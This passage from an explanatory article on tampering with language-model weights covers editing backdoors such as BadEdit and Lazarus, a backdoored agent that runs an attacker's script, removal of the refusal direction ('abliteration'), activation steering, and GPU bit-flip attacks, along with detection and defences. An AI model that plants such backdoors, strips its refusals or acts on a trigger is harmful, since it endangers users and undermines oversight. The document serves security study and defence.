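PoisonGPT showed that someone with public tools could edit a well-known model and offer it for download on a major site, but not that this would deceive anyone. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the model had over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh, then Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the people who downloaded it probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it. The page warned visitors that this was not the real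 EleutherAI, though it did not mention the planted falsehood. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload models under its real name, so the deception depended on users overlooking a missing letter in the account name.

The demonstration had no secret trigger, so anyone who asked about the moon landing could discover the falsehood. Huynh and Hardouin did not report how often the false answer appeared under different wordings or whether it survived further training. They had a commercial interest, since Mithril was about to launch a tool for certifying where models come from.

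### BadEdit: a backdoor from 15 examples

A factual edit concerns one subject, but a backdoor's trigger has to work in any text, even though a model represents the same word differently in different contexts. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) adapted editing to insert backdoors, using only 15 example texts for each. An edit took two minutes on GPT-2 XL and a little over six on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights.

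BadEdit planted backdoors for four tasks. A rare word in the prompt was meant to make the model call any film review negative, classify any news story as sport, give Hungarian as anyone's mother tongue, or express dislike of any topic. The table shows the attack success rate before and after further training on clean data, which was the task's full training set for reviews and news, and a general collection of instructions and answers for the other two tasks.

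| Task | GPT-2 XL, after editing | GPT-2 XL, after clean training | GPT-J, after editing | GPT-J, after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% |
| News topics | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% | 85.1% |
| Mother tongues | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| Opinions | 96.4% | 82.5% | 96.9% | 84.4% |

Without the edits, the models expressed a negative opinion in about 4 to 8 per cent of the opinion tests that contained the trigger and almost never gave the attacker's answer in the other tasks, so the edits caused nearly all of these successes.

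The edit had little measured effect on inputs without the trigger. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the edited GPT-2 XL classified 86.08 per cent of reviews correctly, against 86.12 per cent for the original. On an unrelated reading test, it scored 44.3 per cent, against 44.5 for the original. Without worked examples, the original model classified only 57.8 per cent of the reviews correctly, and guessing would score about 50. An unchanged score on that version of the test is therefore weak evidence that the edit did no harm.

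The persistence results are consistent with the sleeper-agent experiments, but BadEdit was tested less severely. Li and colleagues did not try adversarial training, and their main models were small and already old in 2024. In additional tests on Falcon and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, the backdoors worked between 91.6 and 100 per cent of the time before any further training. The larger models seemed to need more examples to reach the same success rate.

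The edit gave the attacker more control over particular words than over the model's judgement. When the prompt used "Bad" instead of "Negative" as the label for a hostile review, the attack's success rate without worked examples fell from 100 per cent to 61.5 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 58.3 per cent in GPT-J. Rewording the rest of the prompt usually had less effect. An attacker who does not know how a victim will phrase the task therefore cannot rely on the rates in the table.

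### Later editing backdoors

Later work extended editing to chat models and to more flexible behaviour. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) planted backdoors in two chat models, each with 7 billion weights, using fewer than 30 examples and under 500 seconds of editing. When triggered, the models still completed the user's task but included the attacker's message in the answer. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reviews several newer variants. One from 2025 is triggered by a concept instead of a fixed word. Others, from 2025 and 2026, make a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present.

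In 2026, language models began to edit other models' weights. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) describes how Takehi and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Given only a prompt stating the goal, GPT-6 Astra inspected the weights and changed them directly, without training. Another researcher, Penha, then used Google's Gemini to plant a backdoor in the same model, which made it answer a harmless question about the weather with a reply of the attacker's choosing. People who want to change a model in this way may no longer need to understand how to do it.

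### Editing works without knowing where a fact is

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit, and the success of their edits seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether tracing results predicted editing success. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they used tracing to measure how much of the fact a layer carried, then measured how well ROME could overwrite the fact by editing that layer.

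Edits did not work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact, which suggests that an edit does not have to reach the place where a fact is stored. At the layer that ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

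These figures are probably due partly to how little success varied. ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored the edits on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods. Tracing also added almost nothing when they tried erasing or strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help. It did best in an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where it explained about 3 per cent more of the variation.

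This is consistent with the averages that Meng and colleagues reported. Across many facts, both the tracing effects and the best edits tend to fall in the early to middle layers, but for any one fact the tracing result is not a useful guide to which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change in one layer can override the contributions of several others.

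An attacker with a mistaken theory of the network can therefore still succeed, as long as they can try an edit and test the result. In BadEdit, for instance, Li and colleagues also chose their layers by tracing, but when they tried others, the backdoor worked almost every time across a wide range of middle layers. The finding is a warning to interpretability researchers, many of whom had confirmed their claims about where a behaviour resides by editing that place and watching the behaviour change. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual statements in models with up to 6 billion weights, and they expect that interpretability will eventually help people edit models.

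### What else an edit changes

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may not also place it in France or stop listing it as a Seattle landmark, although a person would draw both conclusions. Meng and colleagues note that ROME works in one direction, so changing a model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's most famous landmark. An edited model may also produce made-up supporting details. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, it generated text saying that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine, though the edit included neither claim.

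In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how far planted falsehoods spread. ROME made Llama3-8B-Instruct give the false answer 99 per cent of the time. The falsehood carried over to 58 per cent of closely related questions, such as those that used another name for the same subject. When a question required several steps of reasoning from the falsehood, the model reached the conclusion that followed from it only 21 per cent of the time, up from 16 per cent before the edit. Someone who asks several questions about the subject may therefore notice that the answers conflict.

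The edits also changed most answers to unrelated questions in the test, leaving only 42 per cent the same. Yet general benchmark scores barely fell. After the team planted misinformation with ROME, the average score dropped from 62.2 to 61.1 per cent on a set of yes-or-no questions and from 33.0 to 31.9 on a set of open questions. A normal benchmark score, like PoisonGPT's, therefore shows that a model is still generally competent, but not that an edit changed only its target.

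Damage grows as edits accumulate. In the two-number example, an editor can change the values for two perpendicular keys independently, but any third key overlaps with at least one of them. A layer whose keys have n numbers can have at most n mutually perpendicular keys, and real keys overlap well before that limit. MEMIT, a successor to ROME developed by Meng's team, spreads changes over several layers and can alter thousands of facts at once. But Mao and colleagues cite studies in which editing made models forget other knowledge and reason less well. In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues published a revised ROME to stop models from collapsing after a series of edits.

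Repeated editing can also make a model harder to interpret. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares edited and unedited copies of Google's Gemma-2-2B using a second network that re-expresses the model's computations in a more readable form. The second network became much less accurate as the number of edits grew, so the study made only one edit per model.

Long outputs are harder to control than short ones. In the BadEdit experiments, the models produced the planted words and then continued on their own, and some followed "I don't like" with racist abuse that the researchers had not asked for. Li and colleagues limited replies to 30 tokens in their main experiments, so their success rates are weak evidence about longer text. Backdoors that fix only a compliant opening have a related weakness. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) points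 out that the model may start to comply and then refuse. Zeng and colleagues observe that ROME-type edits lose exact control over each token as the planted text gets longer. This matters most for agents, since a command with one wrong token may not run. Zeng and colleagues' own method, Lazarus, addresses this problem by editing dormant neurons.

### Finding and undoing an edit

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights. After a single ROME edit, the difference W′ − W is zero for every matrix except the edited one, where it has rank one. Anyone who suspected PoisonGPT could have compared it with EleutherAI's original this way. The comparison is much less clear if someone has also fine-tuned the model for a legitimate reason, because fine-tuning changes many weights. It is impossible if no trusted copy exists.

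Early detectors that worked without the original model for comparison needed to know which facts to check. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that simple classifiers could reliably distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using a model's activations or output probabilities, across two models and four editing methods. But an auditor who does not know what an attacker planted would have to guess it first. *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) went further by sorting edits into harmless updates and various malicious kinds, and its best classifier was wrong 13.82 per cent of the time.

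In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues removed the need for a list of suspect facts. They trained part of a model on 600 edited matrices to name the planted answer when given a new edited matrix. It was right for 99 per cent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 91 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. For kinds of facts that had not appeared in training, it was right for 87 per cent of edits in Qwen. In the Space Needle case, the method would recover "Paris" but not the Space Needle, though knowing the answer would still narrow the search considerably.

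They also tried to undo edits. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An edit has to be strong to change the model's answer, so it tends to be among the largest pieces, and removing those pieces may remove it. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had almost the same direction as the edit, and removing the top 11 pieces restored the model's original next word for 94 per cent of edits. In newer models the edit was spread over several pieces, and removal restored the original word for at most 80 per cent of edits in Llama 3 and 63 per cent in Qwen2.5, where about a quarter of the planted answers remained. Removing the pieces from Llama 3 did not lower its scores on six language tests.

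The same operation can also help show whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed up to 15 of the largest pieces, one after another, and counted how many different continuations the model gave for random passages of text. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations with an edited matrix and 1.37 with an unedited one. The gap was smaller in Llama 3, which averaged 1.84 with an edited matrix and 1.36 with an unedited one.

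Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found that detectors trained on one editing method did not generalise well to others, and they consider weight edits difficult to reverse without the original model. The results for GPT-2 XL show that reversal is sometimes possible, but the weaker results for Qwen2.5 suggest that defenders cannot rely on it in newer models. Youssef and colleagues tested their methods on false facts, which appear whenever someone asks the right question. It is not known how well the methods would work on a backdoor like BadEdit's.

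## Lazarus: a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

Lazarus, which Microsoft published in November 2026, is more precise than ROME-type edits because it controls each token of a planted command separately. Zeng and colleagues, from Microsoft's research division and the team that tests its AI systems by attacking them, made three open models produce a chosen command by editing six or seven neurons in each. They named the method after the man raised from the dead in the Gospel of John because the neurons had been dormant.

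The attacker must be able to change a model's checkpoint, the file that stores its weights, before anyone uses the model. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists who might have this access: an insider, someone with a stolen account or a way into the software that builds the model, and anyone who publishes a modified model on a public site. The attacker does not need to control the agent software, its instructions or the victim's machine. Many people who run open models already use altered checkpoints, in the form of compressed, fine-tuned or merged copies that third parties have uploaded.

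### Neurons with almost nothing to do

In the film-review network, an attacker could set w₃ to any value because ordinary reviews never used it. Similarly, large models have whole neurons that contribute a little on normal inputs, but so little that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions.

Zeng and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token:

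KL = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the changed model's, and the sum runs over every possible token. The sum is zero when the two models agree. In Qwen3.6-27B and Nemotron-Terminal-8B, switching off 128 neurons in the last MLP block left the average KL divergence below 0.001. A standard inequality limits the probability that moves from some tokens to others to at most √(KL/2), which is about 2.2 percentage points on average.

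The researchers gave a few such neurons a new function and left all the other weights unchanged. Each of these neurons stays almost inactive until the trigger appears, then pushes the model strongly towards one token of the command. A seven-token command therefore needs about seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block of the Nemotron model.

Simple probes on the activations detected whether a trigger was present with over 96 per cent accuracy in all three models before any editing, so the attacker does not have to teach the model to recognise the trigger. The small number of neurons also does little to limit the damage, because the command can fetch a longer script, as in Hu and colleagues' pretraining attack, and the agent runs that script with whatever permissions it has.

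### How often the command appeared

The main tests used a harmless command that only printed a marker. One kind of trigger was an ordinary word or phrase that came up naturally in about half of the agents' sessions, in either the model's own text or a tool's output. The other was a fixed sentence that the researchers added to the user's request. The table gives the results for the naturally occurring trigger in two of the models.

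| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used for the edit | Success with the trigger | Appearances without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% |

With only 23 examples, the Nemotron edit worked almost every time. Adding more mainly kept the edited model's ordinary predictions closer to the original model's, cutting the KL divergence from 0.018 to 0.0022. In Qwen, the divergence was low from the start, and adding examples mainly raised the success rate.

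The third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, produced the command in 98.7 per cent of sessions with the added sentence and 100 per cent with the natural trigger. These figures come from the sessions the researchers used to choose among versions of the edit, so they are probably too high. Qwen scored 98 per cent or more at that stage, but only 83.7 per cent in the final test with the natural trigger.

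The command never appeared without the trigger, which is good evidence that the backdoor is rarely exposed by such leaks, but does not rule them out. An event that never occurs in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. The Nemotron test included 2,169 sessions without the natural trigger, so its result is compatible with leaks in up to about 0.14 per cent of such sessions.

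Some of the success of the natural trigger's edit may depend on the subject of the session rather than on the trigger itself. Sessions that contained the trigger tended to be about different things from those that did not, and a probe could partly tell the two groups apart before the trigger appeared. The added sentence is a cleaner test because the researchers inserted it into requests that would not otherwise have contained it. The Nemotron edit worked at least 98.8 per cent of the time with that trigger too.

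The edits had little effect on Qwen's scores on ordinary tests. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original solved 61.7 per cent of the 2025 set and the two edited copies solved 57.5 and 60.4 per cent. On the 2026 set, the original solved 65.8 per cent and the copies 65.4 and 65.8. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for command-line agents, the original completed 41 of 88 tasks (46.6 per cent) and each copy completed 37 (42.0 per cent). With only one attempt at each task, chance alone could produce that difference.

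### Recorded sessions and live ones

Most of these success rates come from tests on recorded sessions. The researchers gave the edited model a recording up to the point where the command should begin, then checked whether it predicted each token of the command, given the correct tokens before it. The model did not have to write the command itself, and no command was executed.

Zeng and colleagues also let the Nemotron model write freely from a recorded point for up to two responses. It produced the command in 98.9 per cent of sessions with the added sentence and 98.7 per cent with the natural trigger, so testing on recordings had not inflated the success rate for this model. But the command also appeared in 0.14 per cent of the sessions without the natural trigger, or about three out of 2,169. At that rate, an agent would produce the command about 14 times in 10,000 such sessions, which might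 expose the backdoor. They report no test of this kind for Qwen or Gemma.

The evidence for a complete attack is a single demonstration, which The Hacker News describes. A Nemotron model with ten edited neurons behaved normally for three turns while repairing a web server. When the server returned a connection error, the model issued a command that downloaded a script and ran it inside the test container with full administrator rights. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence can work, but not how often it would. The researchers say that triggered models still need to be tested while acting freely.

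An attacker also needs to know what command format the victim's agent program expects, because these programs use different formats and ignore text that does not fit. Zeng and colleagues tried to make one edit to Qwen work with several programs by training it on 15 formats, which took 60 neurons instead of six. The complete command, correctly punctuated, appeared in 74.8 per cent of triggered sessions for one program whose format was in the training data, 26.2 per cent for another, and 40 per cent for a program whose format was not. For the program with the 26.2 per cent rate, 88 of the 96 failures had every word of the command right but an error elsewhere in the format. The figure of fewer than ten neurons therefore applies to a short command for an agent whose format the attacker knows.

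The study does not test whether the backdoor survives further training. Training on clean text would probably change the edited neurons little, for the same reason that ordinary reviews never changed w₃. A defender might also switch off all the neurons that do little on clean text, as researchers proposed for image classifiers in 2018. Zeng and colleagues consider the edited neurons likely candidates for this pruning but did not establish whether it would remove the command.

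### An AI agent found the core idea

In February 2026, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, discovered that someone could edit dormant neurons individually and chain them to produce a command. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, the Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of Zeng's co-authors, had asked it to investigate whether a model could be backdoored without retraining. The agent then identified the dormant neurons and refined the attack over several experiments. The researchers conclude that coding assistants make such attacks easier to engineer.

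The team told security staff at Microsoft and at outside organisations about the finding, then spent the following months testing it on more models before publishing in November. Software companies often delay publication so that they can fix a flaw first. No single fix was available here, because the attack exploits spare capacity that the researchers found in every model they tested, so they used the time to develop detection methods and advice. Microsoft has not seen any attacker use the technique. Zeng and colleagues want developers to use AI agents routinely to look for such weaknesses, and to keep serious ones confidential until defences are ready.

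### Audits without the original weights

Microsoft's public announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. To test this, Zeng and colleagues assembled 114 edited checkpoints (19 for each combination of three models and two kinds of trigger) and 103 clean ones (the three original models and 100 other public models).

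Two language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, audited every checkpoint in separate sessions of up to two hours. They could examine the checkpoint's weights and run it, but they had no original to compare it with and no information about the attack method, trigger, command or location of the edit. They had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
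|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

The last column includes four audits that failed to finish. Almost all of GPT-6 Astra's results in that column are abstentions, and its usefulness as an auditor depends on how a buyer treats them. A buyer who rejected every model without a clear verdict would reject all 103 clean models. A buyer who accepted every model that GPT-6 Astra did not flag would accept 31 of the 114 edited models.

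Claude Opus 5.5 usually reached a decision, but it called 47 edited checkpoints clean. If half of all checkpoints were edited, about 31 per cent of those it called clean would contain a backdoor, compared with about 22 per cent of those on which GPT-6 Astra gave no decision.

An earlier trial shows how easily such an audit can look better than it is. Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the planted marker, but its instructions included an example location that happened to be one of the edited neurons. Claude Opus 5 also mistook a normal pattern of activations for tampering when it was given the same instructions and the unedited model. Zeng and colleagues disclose both problems and treat the trial as exploratory.

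They also built a small detector specifically for Lazarus. It checks the last MLP block for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small compared with the others, and for a neuron whose output points towards one token. They got some of these measurements from a language model that had seen the attack code, and derived the rest from the way the attack works. They fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints, or 91.4 per cent, and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, or 9.7 per cent. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 26 per cent.

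The detector may do much worse on other backdoors. All the edited checkpoints came from applying one method to three models, and many differed only in how the researchers had tuned the edit, so the training set contained close relatives of the test cases. Most of the clean checkpoints came from other models, so the detector may have learned partly to recognise the three models instead of the edits. It also examines only the last block, whereas ROME and BadEdit usually change earlier layers. The two language-model auditors were not trained on these checkpoints, but their success rates also apply only to Lazarus edits. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient test could detect the backdoor in certain other constructions.

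### What a flag is worth

Let r be the share of checkpoints that someone has edited, t the share of edited checkpoints that an auditor flags, and f the share of clean ones that it flags. The chance that a flagged checkpoint really is edited is

rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Nobody knows r for public models. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, so that a library of 100,000 checkpoints contains 100 edited ones. The purpose-built detector would flag about 91 of those and about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 0.9 per cent of its flags would be correct. GPT-6 Astra would flag about 73 edited checkpoints and 970 clean ones, so about 7 per cent of its flags would be correct. For Claude Opus 5.5, 2.8 per cent would be correct.

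The detector catches the most backdoors, but its flags are the least reliable because it also flags the most clean models. GPT-6 Astra's 7 per cent is uncertain because it depends on a single false positive in 103 audits. That result is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of 5 per cent, at which only about 1.4 per cent of its flags would be right.

A flag from GPT-6 Astra still makes an edit about 70 times as likely as before, which would justify a closer look. Flags are also more likely to be correct when there is already reason for suspicion. If 1 in 10 of the checkpoints on a compromised server had been altered, about 51 per cent of the detector's flags and 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's would be correct.

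### Comparing a model with its original

A trusted copy of the original weights largely removes this problem. If two checkpoints are supposed to be identical, any difference means one has been changed, so the test can't flag a clean model by mistake. Users can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the publisher lists. If the hashes differ, subtracting one set of weights from the other would locate the change, as with a ROME edit. For the main Nemotron edit, it would show changes in only seven neurons.

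Papailiopoulos said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" and that reliable detection requires the original weights (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared original before use and after each update.

Fine-tuning and compression make this comparison harder, but they usually change many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. If fine-tuning had altered each neuron's weights by 1 or 2 per cent, a neuron with completely rewritten weights would stand out. This reasoning is sound for the edits that Microsoft studied, but Zeng and colleagues did not measure how well it works in practice, as they ran all their detection tests without an original model to compare against.

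Legitimate changes can also be large or unusual. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Someone, usually an individual, has altered each model's weights to stop it refusing requests, and users have downloaded some of these models millions of times. Every one differs from its original, so a difference alone cannot show whether whoever removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

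Users sometimes have no original to compare a model with. The publisher of a fine-tuned model may not name the base model, or may have started from weights that were never released. Microsoft advises users to reject any model without a verifiable original, according to *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report on the company's guidance. Developers cannot follow that advice for a model they have just trained. If an insider edits the weights before anyone saves a trusted copy, the edited version becomes the original, and every later comparison will match. A backdoor that entered through the training data would also be in the original, so comparison would miss it too.

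Developers can reduce this gap by saving a copy of the model after each stage of training and cryptographically signing a record of what they did to it. A recipient can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since, but not whether the model was safe at the time of signing. Microsoft therefore also recommends measures that work even if a backdoor gets through: giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their internet access, and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. An agent that cannot reach the attacker's server cannot download the script, even if the backdoor makes it try.

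## Interference with a model while it runs

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered a model's file, but it cannot detect changes made after a computer loads the weights. An attacker with access to the running program can shift the model's activations, and one who can disturb the computer's memory can change the loaded weights. Neither attack alters the signed file on disk.

### Steering with a fixed vector

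In activation steering, the operator adds the same list of numbers, the steering vector, to a network's activations each time it processes a token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h represents the activations at one layer, v is the vector and α sets its strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that yields too easily. It tells a user who has fainted to go to hospital, but when the user objects that it was probably stress, it agrees. To make it firmer, developers compare its activations on texts in which an assistant stands by an honest assessment with those on texts in which an assistant drops one to please the user, and use the average difference as v.

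Suppose h = (1, 2) and v = (0.8, −0.6), which has length one. The reading of h along v is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which is slightly towards giving in. With α = 3, the activations become (3.4, 0.2) and the reading rises by 3, to 2.6. Later layers compute from the shifted activations, so the model gives the firmer answer in its usual style.

A steering vector shifts a model's tendencies but does not determine its exact words. Barez and colleagues write that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to make them, that they can stop working without any error signal, and that a written instruction often controls a model better. These weaknesses limit attackers as much as developers.

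### The direction behind refusals

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each model, refusal depended largely on a single direction in the activations. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers erased the direction, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests as well, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

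The size of the effect varied between model families. Three Qwen models complied with 7 to 9.5 per cent of another 159 harmful requests before they were altered, and with 78 to 84 per cent afterwards. Three Llama 2 models, which had complied with at most 0.5 per cent, reached only 4 to 23 per cent while they kept their developer's standard opening instruction. Anyone who runs the model can delete that instruction, and without it the altered Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 per cent of the requests.

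General ability hardly changed. In the largest model of each family, scores on a broad knowledge test moved by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1 to 3.5 points.

This is the clearest case of interpretability research helping attackers as well as defenders. Arditi and colleagues wanted to understand refusal, but their finding also gave anyone with a copy of the weights a way to disable it, for under $5 of computing on a model with 70 billion weights. They argue that this does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning. But their method, unlike fine-tuning, does not require examples of harmful answers. Young (2026) explains in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the finding is the basis of the original form of abliteration, the practice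 used to make the thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

Defenders gained an explanation of some text-only attacks. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that a string of characters that defeats refusals also suppressed the refusal direction to about its level on a harmless request. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that all six kinds of jailbreak they measured (prompts written to get around refusals) weakened the direction, by up to 83 per cent. Black-box attackers therefore disturb the same mechanism without seeing it, which gives developers a specific mechanism to strengthen.

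### Is it really one direction?

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two later studies, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a task beyond the model's abilities. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, the similarity between the directions for these sets was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for some pairs. Yet adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected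 how the model refused.

Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, models stopped refusing dangerous requests but still declined about 30 to 50 per cent of incomplete or impossible ones. Removing a direction built from all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind. The single-direction account is therefore wrong as a full description of what happens inside the model, but roughly right about how little an attacker has to change. Coalson and Hong say that refusal "fails open", because losing one direction is enough to disable it even when others exist.

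### Attempts to make refusal harder to remove

Coalson and Hong tried to build spare refusal mechanisms into models. They removed the refusal directions they had found so far, retrained the model until it refused without them, and repeated this. The six jailbreaks then succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time on average across five models, which still complied with 88.5 per cent of harmless prompts. Those jailbreaks come from attackers who can only send text, whereas someone who holds the weights can also look for the new directions or fine-tune the model.

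Young reviews several defences against attackers with that access. Training Llama-3-8B to refuse while its refusal direction is missing cut the success rate of direct removal from 53 to 10 per cent. Another team planted decoy directions to mislead the search, cutting the success rate in a similar model from 88.7 to 18 per cent. But a stronger form of removal still succeeded 79 to 98 per cent of the time against defences designed to resist fine-tuning, compared with 99 per cent with no defence. Young also warns that a defence claimed to be durable can fail when an attack changes slightly.

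Newer models are not reliably better at resisting the removal of refusal. Young tested five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer release, on 972 harmful prompts. After removal by methods that target directions, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less refusal than the older one and 37 points more. The increase was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in the OLMo family.

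Developers can also limit what an attacker could extract by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Barez and colleagues describe work in which developers filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, although a model with web access might still look the information up. Removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it lacks. In a study that Young cites, removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 per cent, but the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

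### Changing a few bits in memory

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, and one wrong bit can change a number enormously. In a common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can turn 0.6 into about 39,000, or 0 into 2. If w₁ in the film-review network changed from 0.6 to about 39,000, the network would count every review with a word of praise as favourable, and an ordinary test would expose the damage. Changing w₃ from 0 to 2 would create the same kind of backdoor as setting it to 5, and ordinary tests would again miss it.

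Large networks are vulnerable too. According to *SBFA* (2025), changing one well-chosen bit can ruin a language model's accuracy, whereas earlier attacks needed to change about 3 to 10. *Rotated Robustness* (2026), which proposes a defence that requires no retraining, cites a 2025 paper in which changing one bit planted a backdoor in a neural network.

An attacker who knows which bit matters still needs a way to change it. Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips, can let one program change bits that it has no permission to touch. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed that Rowhammer affects graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. Only one of the three GPUs they tested was vulnerable, with error correction switched off, and they found only eight changeable bits in the four memory banks they examined. That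 was still enough to cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to under 1 per cent, according to Red Hot Cyber's news report on the work, *GPUHammer* (2025).

Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single wrong one, stopped the early attacks but is no longer enough by itself. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of workstation GPU and found roughly 72,000 to 377,000 changed bits per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 in the first study. The attacker needs only an ordinary account that can run programs on the GPU, such as a customer's account on a shared cloud machine. With error correction on, the researchers could still crash one GPU about once an hour and gain full administrator rights. They did not use these errors to plant a chosen behaviour in a model, but an attacker with administrator rights can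 change loaded weights directly.

NVIDIA, which makes these GPUs, learned of the problem in April 2026 and published guidance in August. OSG (2026), a network for shared scientific computing, passed on the main advice: keep error correction on, restrict which parts of the computer's memory a GPU can reach, review who shares each machine, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone does not fix the fault.

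The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes a demonstration in October 2026 in which the security company Eclypsium remotely altered the weights of running models in less than a minute, aiming to change particular answers. One model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Two independent hardware experts endorsed the findings, while NVIDIA replied that strong protection of memory access blocks such attacks. The report gives no success rates and no information about what else the changes affected, so it is evidence that targeted changes are possible, but not that they are reliable.

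### When interference is worth the trouble

Someone who controls the whole serving system can rewrite answers before users see them, add hidden instructions to every prompt, or serve a different model. Steering adds little to these abilities except secrecy. Hidden instructions and rewritten answers leave text that a colleague might find in the logs, whereas a steered model's logs contain only what the user typed and what the model produced. But the program must contain code that adds the steering vector, and a reviewer can see that the vector is there even if they cannot tell what it does.

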